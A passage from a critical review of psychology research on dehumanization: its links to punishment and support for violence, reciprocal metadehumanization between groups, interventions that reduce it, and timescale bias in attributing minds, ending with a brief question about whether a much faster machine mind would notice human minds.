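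| Traits | Unique to humans | Shared with animals |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 78.0 | 77.6 |
| Undesirable | 27.9 | 49.8 |

Prisoners with desirable traits did far better, and among them it made no difference whether the traits were uniquely human. The bottom row is harder to interpret because the undesirable human traits were "corrupt", "controlling", "arrogant" and "bitter", while the undesirable shared traits were "uncultured", "unrefined", "unsophisticated" and "stupid". Most people would rather release an unsophisticated prisoner than a corrupt one, whatever they think about humanness. In the other experiment, which compared human traits with traits shared by robots, only desirability mattered.

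These studies seriously weaken the evidence that denying criminals human traits leads people to punish them more. But they cover only one group and one kind of harm, punishment, and Rai and colleagues also wouldn't expect dehumanization to affect punishment. They don't show whether people buy clothes from sweatshops more readily when they see the workers as less able to think and feel.

### Support for killing

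Landry and colleagues studied people who openly deny a group's humanity. They first combined 120 studies with 128,022 participants. Support for violence correlated more strongly with dehumanization (0.35) than with dislike (0.16). Dehumanization and dislike correlated at 0.40. When both were in the same model, dehumanization still predicted support for violence (β = 0.30), but dislike hardly did (β = 0.04, 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.15).

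This result is less decisive than it looks because most of the dislike measures were mild. About 63% of the results for dislike came from measures of general negative feelings, such as coldness toward a group, which correlated with support for violence at only 0.09. Intense emotions such as anger and hatred correlated with it at 0.25, and prejudiced attitudes at 0.33, almost as strongly as dehumanization. If prejudice also correlated with dehumanization at 0.40, a rough calculation gives them nearly equal weight as predictors, about 0.23 for prejudice and 0.26 for dehumanization. The combined studies therefore show that dehumanization is more than coldness toward a group, but provide weaker evidence that it differs from hatred.

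Landry and colleagues recognized this problem and surveyed 3,773 people affected by, or following, four violent conflicts. This time they also measured contempt, anger, disgust and hatred, and asked how immoral and unintelligent the other group seemed. To measure dehumanization, they combined a version of the Ascent scale with statements such as that the group's members "don't seem truly human". The last column shows how well dehumanization predicted support for violence after adjusting for all the forms of dislike and, in most samples, for aggressive and authoritarian tendencies:

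| Respondents | Violence they might support | Correlation | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | Killing Russian soldiers, Islamic terrorists or pedophiles | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Russians | War crimes against Ukrainians | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Ukrainians | War crimes against Russians | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Jewish Israelis | Genocidal violence against Palestinians | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Palestinians | Genocidal violence against Israelis | 0.54 | 0.35 |
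| Indian Hindus | Killing Muslim extremists | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Indian Muslims | Killing Hindu extremists | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The link shrank in every sample but never disappeared. In 69% of comparisons, dehumanization was a reliably stronger predictor than the rival measure, and in the rest there was no reliable difference. This result would be surprising in seven different samples if the humanness questions measured only dislike. The Palestinian sample is the least trustworthy, because 83% of the people who began that survey didn't complete it.

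Landry and colleagues asked people who had given a group a low rating whether they meant it literally or metaphorically. Most said literally, and their support for violence was 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale than that of people who meant it metaphorically, with dislike and the rating held constant. In their explanations, many of them described the group as evil, inherently depraved or lacking self-restraint. This suggests that by "literally" they meant more than an insult, but not quite that the group belonged to another species.

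These results seem to contradict Rai and colleagues, who found no link between dehumanization and approval for killing terrorists. The two teams probably measured different things. An American can believe that a terrorist makes plans and feels pain, and still rate him as barely human because he seems evil. Landry and colleagues similarly argue that researchers use "dehumanization" to mean both overlooking people's minds and openly denying their humanity.

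### The experiment on Russian soldiers

To test cause and effect, Landry and colleagues randomly assigned 753 Americans to see material about Russian soldiers in Ukraine or nothing. The material included videos of soldiers expressing guilt and an article about soldiers who had disobeyed orders to advance. It reduced dehumanization by 0.48 standard deviations and support for Ukrainian war crimes against Russian soldiers by 0.40.

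It also reduced every form of dislike, so Landry and colleagues had to estimate statistically how much each change contributed. Dehumanization accounted for −0.24 of a total effect of −0.33, more than any form of dislike did, and seeing the soldiers as less immoral made no separate contribution. This supports the causal claim only if the statistical model is right. The researchers measured all these attitudes in one sitting, so participants may have become less supportive of war crimes first and then rated the soldiers as more human. A soldier's remorse is also a good reason to spare him, whether or not anyone had doubted his humanity.

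All three parts of the research measured *support* for violence rather than violence itself. Landry and colleagues call this a key limitation and suggest using historical records to study actual violence. People who kill may be following orders, trying to impress their comrades or afraid for their own lives, and surveys of the public reveal little about how much the killers' view of their victims adds to these motives. The 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues did measure aggressive behavior, but it described the victims as a "rotten, animalistic bunch". "Rotten" is enough to make people dislike a group, so the experiment can't show which word made people more aggressive.

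### Which harms each account explains

Overlooking people's minds best explains harm that nobody particularly wants to inflict, such as dangerous working conditions or civilian deaths that planners accepted in advance. The people responsible get something they want, and they can enjoy it more easily if the victims' suffering seems slight. Rai and colleagues' surveys support this, although people probably do some of the overlooking afterwards, to excuse the harm.

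Manne, Bloom and Lang better explain show trials, lynchings, revenge and torture meant to degrade. The perpetrators want their victims to feel guilty, ashamed or afraid, so seeing them as mindless would defeat the purpose. Brennan, Enock and Over's results also fit this account, since people punished criminals for seeming corrupt and bitter, which are human failings.

Neither account works as well for violence against an entire population, because nobody can seriously accuse an infant of treason, and killing one brings no obvious profit. Believing that a group is depraved by nature could make even its children seem dangerous, and would make reform or negotiation seem pointless. Open dehumanization is most plausible as a cause here, and Landry and colleagues' surveys link it to support for genocide and war crimes. But hatred is usually present as well, and in wars such as those in Ukraine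 and Gaza, each side may also be reacting to what the other has done to it or said about it.

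## How feeling dehumanized leads groups to dehumanize in return

Psychologists suspect that conflicts persist partly because of metadehumanization, the belief that another group regards one's own as less than human. In the cycle they propose, members of one group come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that another group sees them as subhuman. They take this as an attack on their standing and start to see the other group as less human too. This makes them more willing to support harsh measures against it, such as torture or closed borders. The other group sees those measures as proof that it is despised, and reacts in the same way.

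### The founding studies

Kteily, Hodson and Bruneau (2016) introduced the idea that groups who feel dehumanized dehumanize in return. *They See Us as Less Than Human* reports ten studies with 3,440 people on three continents. In two of the experiments, Americans who learned that Arabs or Muslims blatantly dehumanize Americans dehumanized that group more in return.

People might also assume that others see them the way they see others. If so, dehumanizing Arabs would make Americans feel dehumanized by Arabs, and the correlation between the two would be misleading. A third experiment tested this by getting Americans to dehumanize the out-group more, but this didn't make them feel more dehumanized. A single null result can't rule out the reverse effect, but it suggests that the influence runs mainly from feeling dehumanized to dehumanizing others.

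In their surveys, Kteily, Hodson and Bruneau used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things passes through a third. Americans who felt dehumanized by Arabs were more likely to dehumanize Arabs, and through this to support aggressive policies such as torture. The researchers found the same pattern among Israelis asked about Palestinians and among Hungarians asked about the Roma, where it held even after they accounted for prejudice.

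### Feeling dehumanized and feeling hated

Believing that others dehumanize one's group is different from believing that they dislike it. Researchers call the second belief metaprejudice. A soldier may assume that the enemy hates him but respects him as an opponent. People can also dehumanize a group they don't dislike. Beyond Conflict's *A New Approach to Target Dehumanization* gives the example of those who took Native American children from their families.

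Landry, Ihm and Schooler (2020) compared the two beliefs in an experiment for *Hated but still human*. They gave 464 Americans one of three invented newspaper articles. One described a survey in which Russians called Americans animals, another described Russians who hated Americans, and the third was about Russian geography and climate. These were the average scores afterwards:

| Article | Belief that Russians dehumanize Americans (1–7) | Dehumanization of Russians (0–100) | Coldness toward Russians (0–100) | Hostility (1–7) |
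|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russians see Americans as animals | 5.29 | 19.1 | 39.9 | 3.48 |
| Russians hate Americans | 3.90 | 16.1 | 38.5 | 3.27 |
| Russian geography | 3.15 | 14.1 | 26.1 | 3.20 |

Both hostile articles made readers colder toward Russians by about the same amount, but only the one about animals reliably increased dehumanization. That article also increased hostility, including support for sanctions and military action. A separate group of readers found the articles about equally negative, so the result isn't simply a reaction to worse news.

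The effects were small, though, as five points on a 100-point scale is about a fifth of a standard deviation. Landry, Ihm and Schooler also concluded that feeling dehumanized causes more hostility than feeling hated, but they compared each hostile article with the one about geography rather than with each other. The difference between the two hostile articles was 0.21 points, which by a rough calculation falls just short of statistical significance.

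The effect is better established than its explanation. Kteily, Hodson and Bruneau had found that people dehumanized in return because they felt their group's identity was under threat and wanted to retaliate. Landry, Ihm and Schooler found statistical support for the same explanation. But their participants rated how evolved Russians were before answering any questions about threat or retaliation, so those answers may partly have been attempts to justify the ratings. Answers to the two questions about retaliation were also only weakly correlated (r = 0.17).

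Readers may have rated Russians as less civilized for a simpler reason than a wish for revenge. Calling a whole nation animals is crude and bigoted, and readers may have judged Russians on that evidence.

Reciprocal dehumanization also explains only a small part of why people who feel dehumanized are hostile. In a survey of 366 Americans by the same team, those who felt more dehumanized by Russians were more hostile toward them. After adjustment for political views and feeling disliked, only about a seventh of that link was explained by dehumanizing Russians in return. For hostility toward Arabs, the part explained by reciprocal dehumanization wasn't statistically reliable.

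### How much people exaggerate

The cycle is more troubling because people can overestimate their opponents' hostility. *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans* (Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues, 2020) reports results from a representative sample of 1,056 Americans and a second sample of 2,707. Democrats and Republicans disliked and dehumanized each other equally, but each side thought the other's dislike and dehumanization were about twice as strong as they were.

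For dehumanization in the representative sample, the exaggeration was larger than that. Landry, Ihm and colleagues (2021) give the figures in *Metadehumanization erodes democratic norms during the 2020 presidential election*. Members of each party placed the other about 21 points below their own on the Ascent scale, and each side believed the gap was about 60 points. That is nearly three times the true figure, or 186% more. (The paper itself puts it at "300% more", which is a slip.)

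The 2021 paper repeated the comparison with 861 people just before and just after the result of the 2020 election became clear:

| Gap on the Ascent scale | Actual, before | Believed by the other side, before | Actual, after | Believed by the other side, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans' view of Democrats | 20.2 | 50.2 | 20.8 | 48.5 |
| Democrats' view of Republicans | 31.3 | 51.6 | 28.4 | 51.4 |

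The overestimates were again large, at 20 to 30 points. Some of the apparent exaggeration may come from respondents who hid their own contempt, which would make their side seem less dehumanizing than it is. But people seem fairly willing to admit to dehumanizing political opponents, and they would have to be hiding a lot of contempt to account for overestimates this large.

People make this mistake about more than dehumanization. *The Divide Between Political Parties Feels Big*, a Behavioral Scientist article by members of Moore-Berg's team, reports that both parties thought their disagreement about open borders was about twice as wide as it was. In research with 4,282 people, Lees and Cikara (2020) found that participants overestimated how negatively an out-group would view their group's actions when the groups were competing, but not when they were cooperating. Participants were also too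 pessimistic about the views of unnamed groups and even of fellow members of their own group. So people may expect harsh judgement from anyone in a competitive setting, whatever they think of a particular enemy.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes research in which the great majority of Jews and Arabs opposed violence, but each group thought the other opposed it much less.

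### Feeling seen as fully human

People might return respect just as they return contempt. Metahumanization is the belief that another group sees one's own as fully human. In one of the ten founding studies, Americans who learned that Muslims saw Americans as human saw Muslims as more human in turn. Pavetich and Stathi (2021) followed this up with seven studies of 1,261 people in Canada and Britain, reported in *Meta-Humanization Reduces Prejudice, Even Under High Intergroup Threat*. Participants who learned that the other group saw theirs as human were less prejudiced, and seeing the other group as more human statistically explained the change. One sample was Muslim, and there was still a benefit when people felt that the other group was a serious threat.

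Kosovo is a much harder test because Serbian forces killed about 10,000 Kosovo Albanians in 1998 and 1999 and drove hundreds of thousands from their homes, and Serbia has never apologized. For *Ameliorating War's Shadows*, Borinca, Stathi and Gkinopoulos (2025) told some Kosovo Albanians that Serbs had rated both themselves and Albanians 96 out of 100 for how evolved and civilized they were. Others read that Serbs had given themselves 96 but Albanians only 67. A third group read nothing. The ratings were invented, as participants later learned.

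On a seven-point scale, participants who had read the respectful rating dehumanized Serbs much less (3.13) than those who had read the insulting one (5.16) or nothing (5.14). They were also more willing to have contact with Serbs and felt more at peace with them. The insulting rating didn't increase dehumanization, apparently because participants who had read nothing already believed that Serbs dehumanized them, at least as strongly as those who had read the insult.

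However, participants who had read the insult were less willing to have contact with Serbs than those who had read nothing, even though they didn't dehumanize Serbs more. Something other than reciprocal dehumanization must have caused this reluctance, as with the Americans' hostility toward Russians. Being reminded of an insult may be enough to make people avoid contact.

A difference of two points, around two standard deviations, is very large for one short passage of text. People who expect only contempt may be strongly affected by a sign of respect. But participants rated whether Serbs were "backward", "primitive" and "savage", which are near-opposites of the text's "evolved and civilized", so some may simply have echoed the text. The study also measured attitudes within the same session, so it is unclear whether the change would last once participants saw more hostile news.

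Respect had less effect on people with the most distressing memories of the war. In a second experiment, it also made participants with few such memories less inclined to insist that their own group had suffered more than the other, but it did not do this for those with many. Borinca and colleagues treat this insistence as an obstacle to reconciliation, and it may be one. But Kosovo Albanians have good grounds for thinking their side suffered more in that war, and persuading them otherwise would hardly be progress.

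### Whether the cycle really turns

These experiments show that changing what people believe about another group's view of them can change their view of that group. Each experiment follows a single group through one step, so they don't show a cycle. Most of the surveys measured every attitude at once, so mediation analysis can't establish which came first. A third factor, such as the quality of contact between the groups, could also change both attitudes without either one affecting the other. *Intergroup contact reduces dehumanization and meta-dehumanization* reports that Americans who had better contact with Muslims dehumanized Muslims less six months later and felt less dehumanized by them.

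The election study came closer to a proper test because it questioned the same people twice. Those who felt more dehumanized in the first wave were more willing in the second to bend democratic rules to hurt the other party, and dehumanizing opponents statistically explained part of the link. But the analysis used first-wave measures of both feeling dehumanized and dehumanizing others, so it couldn't show which came first. A better analysis would test whether people who felt more dehumanized in the first wave dehumanized their opponents more by the second than they had before, and whether the reverse was also true.

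Differences between people don't always match changes within them. In *Why partisans feel hated*, Lees, Cikara and Druckman (2024) analyzed repeated surveys from the same election and found that the factors associated with feeling more hated than other people do weren't necessarily associated with coming to feel more hated over time.

Experiments that correct people's exaggerated beliefs about how much the other side dehumanizes them have had mixed results. *Dehumanization threatening democracy*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes one in which partisans felt less dehumanized after the correction but dehumanized their opponents as much as before. In three later experiments, reported in *Reducing explicit blatant dehumanization by correcting exaggerated meta-perceptions*, the correction did reduce dehumanization.

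Even if every step in the cycle occurs, it may not escalate. In the election data, feeling dehumanized and dehumanizing opponents correlated at 0.35. If that link were entirely causal, people who came to feel 10 points more dehumanized by their opponents would dehumanize those opponents only about 3 points more. If the opponents perceived that increase accurately, they would respond with an increase of about 1 point, and the cycle would soon fade. It would keep growing only if each side perceived every increase as more than three times its actual size.

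People exaggerate how much their opponents dehumanize them, and their beliefs don't seem to follow their opponents' real views closely. Before the election result, Democrats dehumanized Republicans by 11 points more than Republicans dehumanized Democrats, yet both parties felt almost equally dehumanized. This doesn't fit well with the last step of the cycle, in which one side's contempt confirms the other side's belief that it is dehumanized. Partisans may get that belief mostly from politicians, the news and their own side's complaints. If so, the belief could keep a conflict going for years even if ordinary opponents became more respectful.

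### When one side is far more powerful

Most of the founding studies asked members of a stronger group how they thought a weaker one saw them. Hungarians who thought the Roma dehumanized them were more hostile toward the Roma, and Israelis who thought Palestinians dehumanized them responded similarly. A group can evidently feel insulted by people who have little power over it, even though powerful people have less need to know what others think of them.

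Kteily and Bruneau (2017) studied less powerful groups in *Backlash*, during the 2016 US Republican presidential primaries. In two studies, Americans who dehumanized Mexican immigrants and Muslims were more likely to support the Republican candidates, especially Donald Trump, and the aggressive policies they proposed. In two others, Latinos and Muslims in the United States felt heavily dehumanized. Those who felt most dehumanized were more supportive of violent rather than nonviolent collective action and less willing to help with counterterrorism.

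This evidence comes closest to showing both halves of the cycle, and it shows how the weaker side's reaction could be used against it. If a Muslim stops talking to the police because they seem to regard Muslims as animals, the police may suspect that person of hiding something. But the studies were correlational, and they didn't follow either side to see whether it responded to the other. Discrimination could also have made people both feel dehumanized and distrust the authorities.

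So the first steps seem to occur on both sides of an unequal relationship, but the consequences are very different. Hungarians who dehumanize the Roma can vote to keep Roma children in separate schools, while the Roma can't do the same to Hungarians. The weaker group is also more likely to be right about how the other side sees it. The best evidence that groups exaggerate how much others dehumanize them comes from two American parties of similar strength, and it may not apply to the Roma, whom Hungarians really do place far lower on the Ascent scale.

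If a group is powerful enough relative to another, it can dehumanize the weaker group without first feeling dehumanized by it. Slaveholders had their own reasons to see enslaved people as less than human, even if they had never wondered what those people thought of them.

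## What reduces dehumanization

Researchers have tried to reduce dehumanization by getting people to think about one person's mind, bringing groups together, correcting false beliefs about opponents, asking people to imagine another point of view, and changing how people see animals. Most of this research measured attitudes rather than behavior, often within minutes of the intervention.

*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of such methods. The researchers collected 252 proposals from academics and campaigners, chose 25, and tested them on 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans. They didn't measure dehumanization, so the results are only indirect evidence about what reduces it. But they used the same control group and questions for every treatment, which makes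 the methods much easier to compare.

### Thinking about one person

Individuation means getting people to consider someone as a particular person rather than as a member of a category. Harris and Fiske tried it in a 2007 follow-up to their study of homeless people and drug addicts. Participants in a scanner looked at photographs and either estimated each person's age or judged a food preference, such as whether the person would like a certain vegetable. Judging a food preference requires a guess about what the person wants, while age can be guessed at a glance. The medial prefrontal cortex was more active when participants judged food preferences.

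It slightly overstates this result to say, as people sometimes do, that it restored the missing response. The study again found a weaker response to disgust-evoking groups, and judgements about those groups engaged a separate part of the region. The region also tends to respond when people think about preferences, so the increase may only show that participants were doing what the researchers asked. It doesn't show that they saw a homeless man as more human afterwards, or that they would have treated him better.

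Some evidence suggests that individuation makes people less willing to cause harm. In Rai and colleagues' thumb-breaking experiment, personal details about the victim reduced this willingness when the motive was money but not when it was punishment. Individuation may therefore reduce harm done out of indifference more than harm done out of anger.

One treatment in the megastudy used short videos of Americans talking about what others might overlook about them. It reduced animosity toward the other party by 9.0 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an average of 5.0 for all 25 treatments. The videos also included a message about democracy, so the personal stories may not account for the whole reduction.

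### Bringing groups together

Contact between groups could reduce dehumanization by making the other side familiar, or by showing people that the other side thinks better of them than they had assumed. Emile Bruneau and three co-authors looked for both changes in 16 samples from five countries. The title of their paper, *Intergroup contact reduces dehumanization and meta-dehumanization*, is a causal claim, but the paper's three kinds of evidence are not equally trustworthy.

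In 12 surveys, 5,388 people answered questions about eight groups. Those who reported better contact with a group dehumanized it less and felt less dehumanized by it. The surveys can't show which came first, because people who already see a group as fully human will probably have more pleasant conversations with its members. A separate sample of 1,103 Americans gives some evidence about the order, since the quality of their contact with Muslims predicted, six months later, how much they dehumanized Muslims and how dehumanized they felt by them. This doesn't rule out a third factor, such as an open-minded personality, that leads to both good contact and respect.

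The remaining part followed 487 American college students. Among them, a semester of online contact with Muslim students, much longer than a typical laboratory treatment, was associated with a drop in both attitudes. However, in this quasi-experiment the researchers didn't assign students to contact at random, and those who choose to spend months talking to foreigners may be unusually ready to change their minds.

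Research on subtler dehumanization has similar limits. *Intergroup Contact and Outgroup Humanization* describes a study by Brown and colleagues in which people who often met out-group members later showed less infrahumanization. Infrahumanization didn't reliably predict later contact, which suggests contact came first. But infrahumanization scores often reflect liking, so participants may simply have come to like the out-group more. The influence may also run both ways. Borinca, Van Assche and colleagues (2023), in *Dehumanization of Outgroup Members and Cross-group Interactions*, argue that seeing a group as human can make people more willing to meet its members.

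Randomized field experiments would provide stronger evidence, and many have now tested whether contact reduces prejudice. They tend to find that it does, but Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, notes signs that researchers have chosen analyses that gave significant results and left disappointing studies unpublished. *Can intergroup contact on social media improve intergroup relations?* (2025) concludes that the field can't yet definitively answer basic questions about contact.

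People may not even need to meet their political opponents to feel less animosity toward them. In the megastudy, the treatment that reduced animosity most, by 10.5 points, was a video of British people bonding in pairs despite their political disagreements. The viewers were American, so they learned nothing about what the other American party thought of them. Perhaps seeing that such a conversation could go well was enough.

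In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats spent ten minutes asking a chatbot that played a Republican about environmental policy. Others debated cats and dogs with a chatbot or played Space Invaders. Immediately afterwards, the 679 participants included in the analysis rated how warmly they felt toward the other side. The experiment therefore can't show whether the benefit lasted or whether anyone came to see Republicans as more human.

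### Correcting beliefs about what opponents think

American partisans greatly overestimate how much their opponents dehumanize them. If they dehumanize their opponents in response, correcting the overestimate should reduce this. In *Reducing explicit blatant dehumanization by correcting exaggerated meta-perceptions*, Alexander Landry and three co-authors tested this idea in three preregistered experiments with 4,154 people. The treatment explained what dehumanization is, showed participants the Ascent of Man scale, and told them that members of each party rate their opponents as more human than those opponents think.

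Across the three experiments, the correction moved ratings of opponents on the Ascent scale by about 16 points out of 100. That is a lot, given that partisans usually place their opponents 20 to 30 points below themselves. The third experiment used a representative sample and questioned 2,127 people again about six days later. These are the effects in standard deviations:

| Attitude toward the other party | Reduction immediately | Reduction after about six days |
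|---|---|---|
| Dehumanization | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Coldness | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Wish to avoid its members | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Willingness to harm it by undemocratic means | 0.10 | 0.06 (not reliable) |

More than half of the effect on dehumanization remained after six days, which is impressive for a short text. But the effects were smallest on the attitudes closest to behavior. The correction also worked less well on Republicans. It reduced their dehumanization of Democrats but never their willingness to harm Democrats by undemocratic means, and their warmer feelings didn't last the week.

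The control group read nothing, which leaves another possible explanation. Participants in the treatment group learned what the Ascent scale measures before using it, so some may have raised their ratings because they knew what a low rating implied. Landry and his co-authors acknowledge that merely mentioning dehumanization may have had some effect. The follow-up six days later makes it less likely that participants were only being polite, but they could still have remembered what they had learned about the scale.

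The second experiment, with 920 people, added a group who learned that their opponents disliked them less than they had thought. This correction reduced coldness more than the correction about dehumanization did, but it reduced dehumanization less. Either the two beliefs have separate effects, or participants tended to adjust whichever attitude the researchers had just brought up.

Corrections don't always work. As *Reducing explicit blatant dehumanization by correcting exaggerated meta-perceptions* notes, Pavetich and Stathi's message of respect from another group didn't reduce dehumanization in four of the five studies that compared it with a neutral control group. Those participants hadn't dehumanized the other group much to begin with, so there was less room for improvement.

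A correction also has to be true. The text in the first two American experiments said that Democrats and Republicans regard each other as equally human. Later research found that this wasn't so, and the researchers removed the claim from the third experiment. The problem is worse where a group is right to feel despised. Borinca and colleagues showed Kosovo Albanians a respectful rating, supposedly from Serbs, that the researchers had invented. A campaign that did the same would be lying, and people who found out would have a new reason for distrust.

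### Imagining another point of view

Telling people to take another person's perspective can make them more sympathetic, but it doesn't seem to make them better at knowing what the other person thinks. Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley ran 25 experiments for *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), in which participants tried to judge things like whether a smile was genuine or what their spouse would enjoy. Instructions to take the other person's perspective didn't consistently improve accuracy and, if anything, reduced it, but talking to the other person did improve it.

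A protector who only imagines the fears of people who are pitied rather than despised may become more sympathetic to them and even surer of knowing what is best for them.

Taking a competitor's perspective can make people behave more selfishly. In *When Perspective Taking Increases Taking* (2006), Epley, Eugene Caruso and Max Bazerman reported four experiments on how people share resources. Considering other people's viewpoints made participants' judgements of fairness less self-centered, but it could also make them take more for themselves. When they imagined what a competitor was thinking, they expected selfishness and acted first. People who see an enemy as scheming would presumably expect even more scheming when they take that enemy's perspective.

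Even without competition, the effects of perspective-taking may be small or brief. One treatment in the megastudy asked partisans to answer political questions as if they had been born into different circumstances. It reduced animosity by only 1.8 points, one of the weakest results among the 25 treatments. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025) notes that perspective-taking reduces open prejudice but that the effects often fade, and attributes this to exercises that arouse emotion without engaging with the other side's arguments.

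More empathy might even widen the gap between groups if people direct it at their own group. Vaes and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults who received oxytocin, a hormone that promotes social bonding, humanized their in-group more relative to the out-group. Many findings about oxytocin have proved hard to replicate, so this result is only a reason to be cautious about empathy as a remedy.

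### Changing how people see animals

Likening people to animals is degrading only if animals rank far below humans. Kimberly Costello and Gordon Hodson therefore tried to narrow that gap in *Exploring the Roots of Dehumanization* (2010). They found that people who thought humans and animals were fairly similar attributed more humanness to immigrants. In an experiment, participants who read about how animals resemble humans felt more empathy for immigrants. They also attributed more humanness to immigrants, and this was true even of highly prejudiced participants.

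The direction in which people compare humans and animals seems to matter. Brock Bastian, Costello and two colleagues found in *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern* (2012) that comparing animals to humans increased moral concern for others, while comparing humans to animals didn't. The first comparison raises the status of animals, but the second could just as easily lower that of people, as racist caricatures do.

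The idea is appealing because it doesn't mention immigrants, so it gives prejudiced people little to argue with. But researchers have mostly tested the method on subtle dehumanization. It also has no obvious bearing on people who are seen as machines or demons. For example, learning that animals are intelligent won't do much to reassure someone who thinks immigrants are dangerous criminals.

### Whether behavior changes

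The megastudy included one small test of behavior, in which participants received 50 cents to divide with a stranger from the other party. Those in the control group gave away 17.6 cents on average, and the treatments raised this by an average of 2.2 cents. Treatments that made people feel warmer toward the other party also tended to make them more generous (r = 0.83 across the treatments), so the effect wasn't limited to survey ratings. But such a small change in giving doesn't show that the treatments would affect behavior when the stakes are higher, such as whether someone refuses to join a mob.

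The improvement in feelings also faded. When Voelkel and colleagues questioned 8,644 people again about two weeks after testing which treatments worked, an average of 32% of the original effect on animosity remained.

Reducing animosity toward the other party didn't reliably reduce support for partisan violence. Across the 25 treatments, the two effects were essentially uncorrelated (r = −0.02). Writing about a likable member of the other party reduced animosity but slightly increased support for undemocratic practices. Experts asked to forecast the results expected these outcomes to move together much more than they did.

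The treatment that most reduced support for violence was a video. It showed partisans learning that the other side was less extreme about immigration, and dehumanized them less, than they had expected. The video lowered support by 2.8 points, from a control average of only 10.8. This fits the idea that feeling dehumanized makes people more willing to use violence, but the effect could also have come from the correction about immigration.

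*Can Exposure to Celebrities Reduce Prejudice?* provides the best evidence of a change outside an experiment. It studied what happened after Mohamed Salah, a visibly Muslim football star, joined Liverpool. Hate crimes in the area fell by 16% relative to a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other places chosen to resemble Liverpool before Salah arrived. Liverpool fans also halved their rate of anti-Muslim tweets relative to fans of other leading clubs. A general improvement in the city's mood from Salah's success could have contributed to these changes, but a separate survey experiment found that drawing attention to his Muslim identity helped people extend their good feelings to other Muslims.

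None of these studies measured both dehumanization and behavior. Landry and his co-authors measured only dehumanization, while the megastudy and the Salah study measured only behavior, so it is still unknown whether making people see a group as more human leads them to treat it better.

### When the stronger side won't take part

Contact, individuation and perspective-taking only work if the people whose views are supposed to change cooperate, and a weaker group can rarely make them. Roma families can invite their Hungarian neighbors to dinner, but the neighbors lose little by staying home. Corrections and videos require less cooperation, since people can come across them without agreeing to take part, but people still have to read or watch them and believe them. Getting people to watch was easier in Salah's case because Liverpool fans already wanted to see him play.

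Contact can also have a drawback for the disadvantaged group. Reimer and Sengupta (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact*, combined 98 studies of 213,085 people from disadvantaged groups and found that, on average, those who had more contact with advantaged groups supported social change less. This is a correlation, and people who are content with their situation may also mix more. But if friendly contact does make a disadvantaged group less inclined to demand change, the group could become better liked without its situation improving.

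Some changes can be made before anyone's attitude improves. Overbeck and Park's findings suggest that people in charge pay closer attention to subordinates they feel responsible for, so an employer could make managers answerable for how their staff fare. A court can order a school to admit Roma children while Hungarian parents still rate the Roma as less evolved. The children would then meet every day, although surveys by Bruneau and his co-authors suggest that much would depend on how well they got along.

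## Whether a much faster mind would notice human minds

Human groups that meet have the advantage of thinking and moving at about the same speed. People would seem to stand almost still to a machine that thought thousands of times faster than a brain, and some writers expect such a machine to see them much as people see plants.

The closest psychological evidence comes from research on timescale bias, the tendency to attribute more mind to things that move at about human speed.

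### Four studies of speed

*Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, 2007) reports four studies. In the first, 240 people rated how fast 22 targets move and how much each appears to have a mind. The targets included humans, dogs, sloths, hummingbirds, sunflowers and rocks. The further a target's speed was from human speed, the less mind people saw in it, with average correlations from −0.44 to −0.63 in three samples. The plants and rocks inflate those figures, since people have other reasons to think a rock is mindless. But even among animals alone, those of middling speed received the highest mind ratings, and brain weight didn't predict the ratings.

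The second study varied the speed of the same targets. Its 63 participants watched films of robots, moving shapes and action figures. Some films ran at about the pace of a human walk, some at 0.07 to 0.45 times that speed, and some at 2.5 to 8 times. Participants saw the most consciousness, intention, thought and intelligence in the targets that moved at a human pace, and the least in the fastest ones. However, the fast films lasted three seconds on average and the slow ones 88, so participants had much less time to form an impression of the fast targets.

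In the third study, 49 students watched people walk down a street in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They rated those walking at an average speed as having the most mind and, this time, the slowest as having the least. The ratings mostly measured perceived ability, since three of the four questions asked how competent, intelligent and smart the person seemed. Leaving out the fourth, which asked about having a mind, gave much the same result.

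In the fourth study, 94 students watched a purple blob ooze down a street and eat a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob moved identically in every version, but the cartoon people behind it moved at the same speed as the blob, about a third as fast, or about three times as fast. Students attributed the most mind to the blob when its speed matched the people's.

This study separates absolute speed from relative speed. If people looked for minds in anything that moved at a meter or two per second, they should have attributed a mind to the blob equally in all three films. A machine with that bias could still recognize human minds however fast it thought, as long as it measured speed by an ordinary clock. If relative speed matters instead, whether the machine recognizes human minds depends on what it compares their speed with.

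But students apparently compared the blob with the people around it. Morewedge and colleagues didn't vary the students' own speed, and they left open whose speed sets the standard. A machine that worked among people might therefore treat human speed as normal, while one that dealt mostly with other machines might find people abnormally slow. The effect was also small, and a rough calculation gives a p-value of 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

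In an undergraduate thesis, *Attributing Mind to Others*, Zhuzha (2011) tested whether people use their own pace as the standard when judging another's mind. Zhuzha secretly timed students as they walked down a hallway to drop off a questionnaire, then showed them a film of someone walking at 3.9, 4.7 or 5.7 kilometers per hour. The students' ratings of the walker's mind did not detectably depend on whether the walker's speed matched their own. The timescale bias didn't appear either, with average ratings of 5.08, 5.08 and 5.14 out of 7 from the slowest walker to the fastest.

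Zhuzha deliberately chose speeds within the normal range. The original films showed slow walkers at 2.4 kilometers per hour or less and fast ones at 7.3 or more. Both stood out from the other pedestrians on the street. The thesis analyzed data from only 64 students, so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, it suggests that a walker has to look odd before speed affects how others see their mind.

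### Less mind, or less likable

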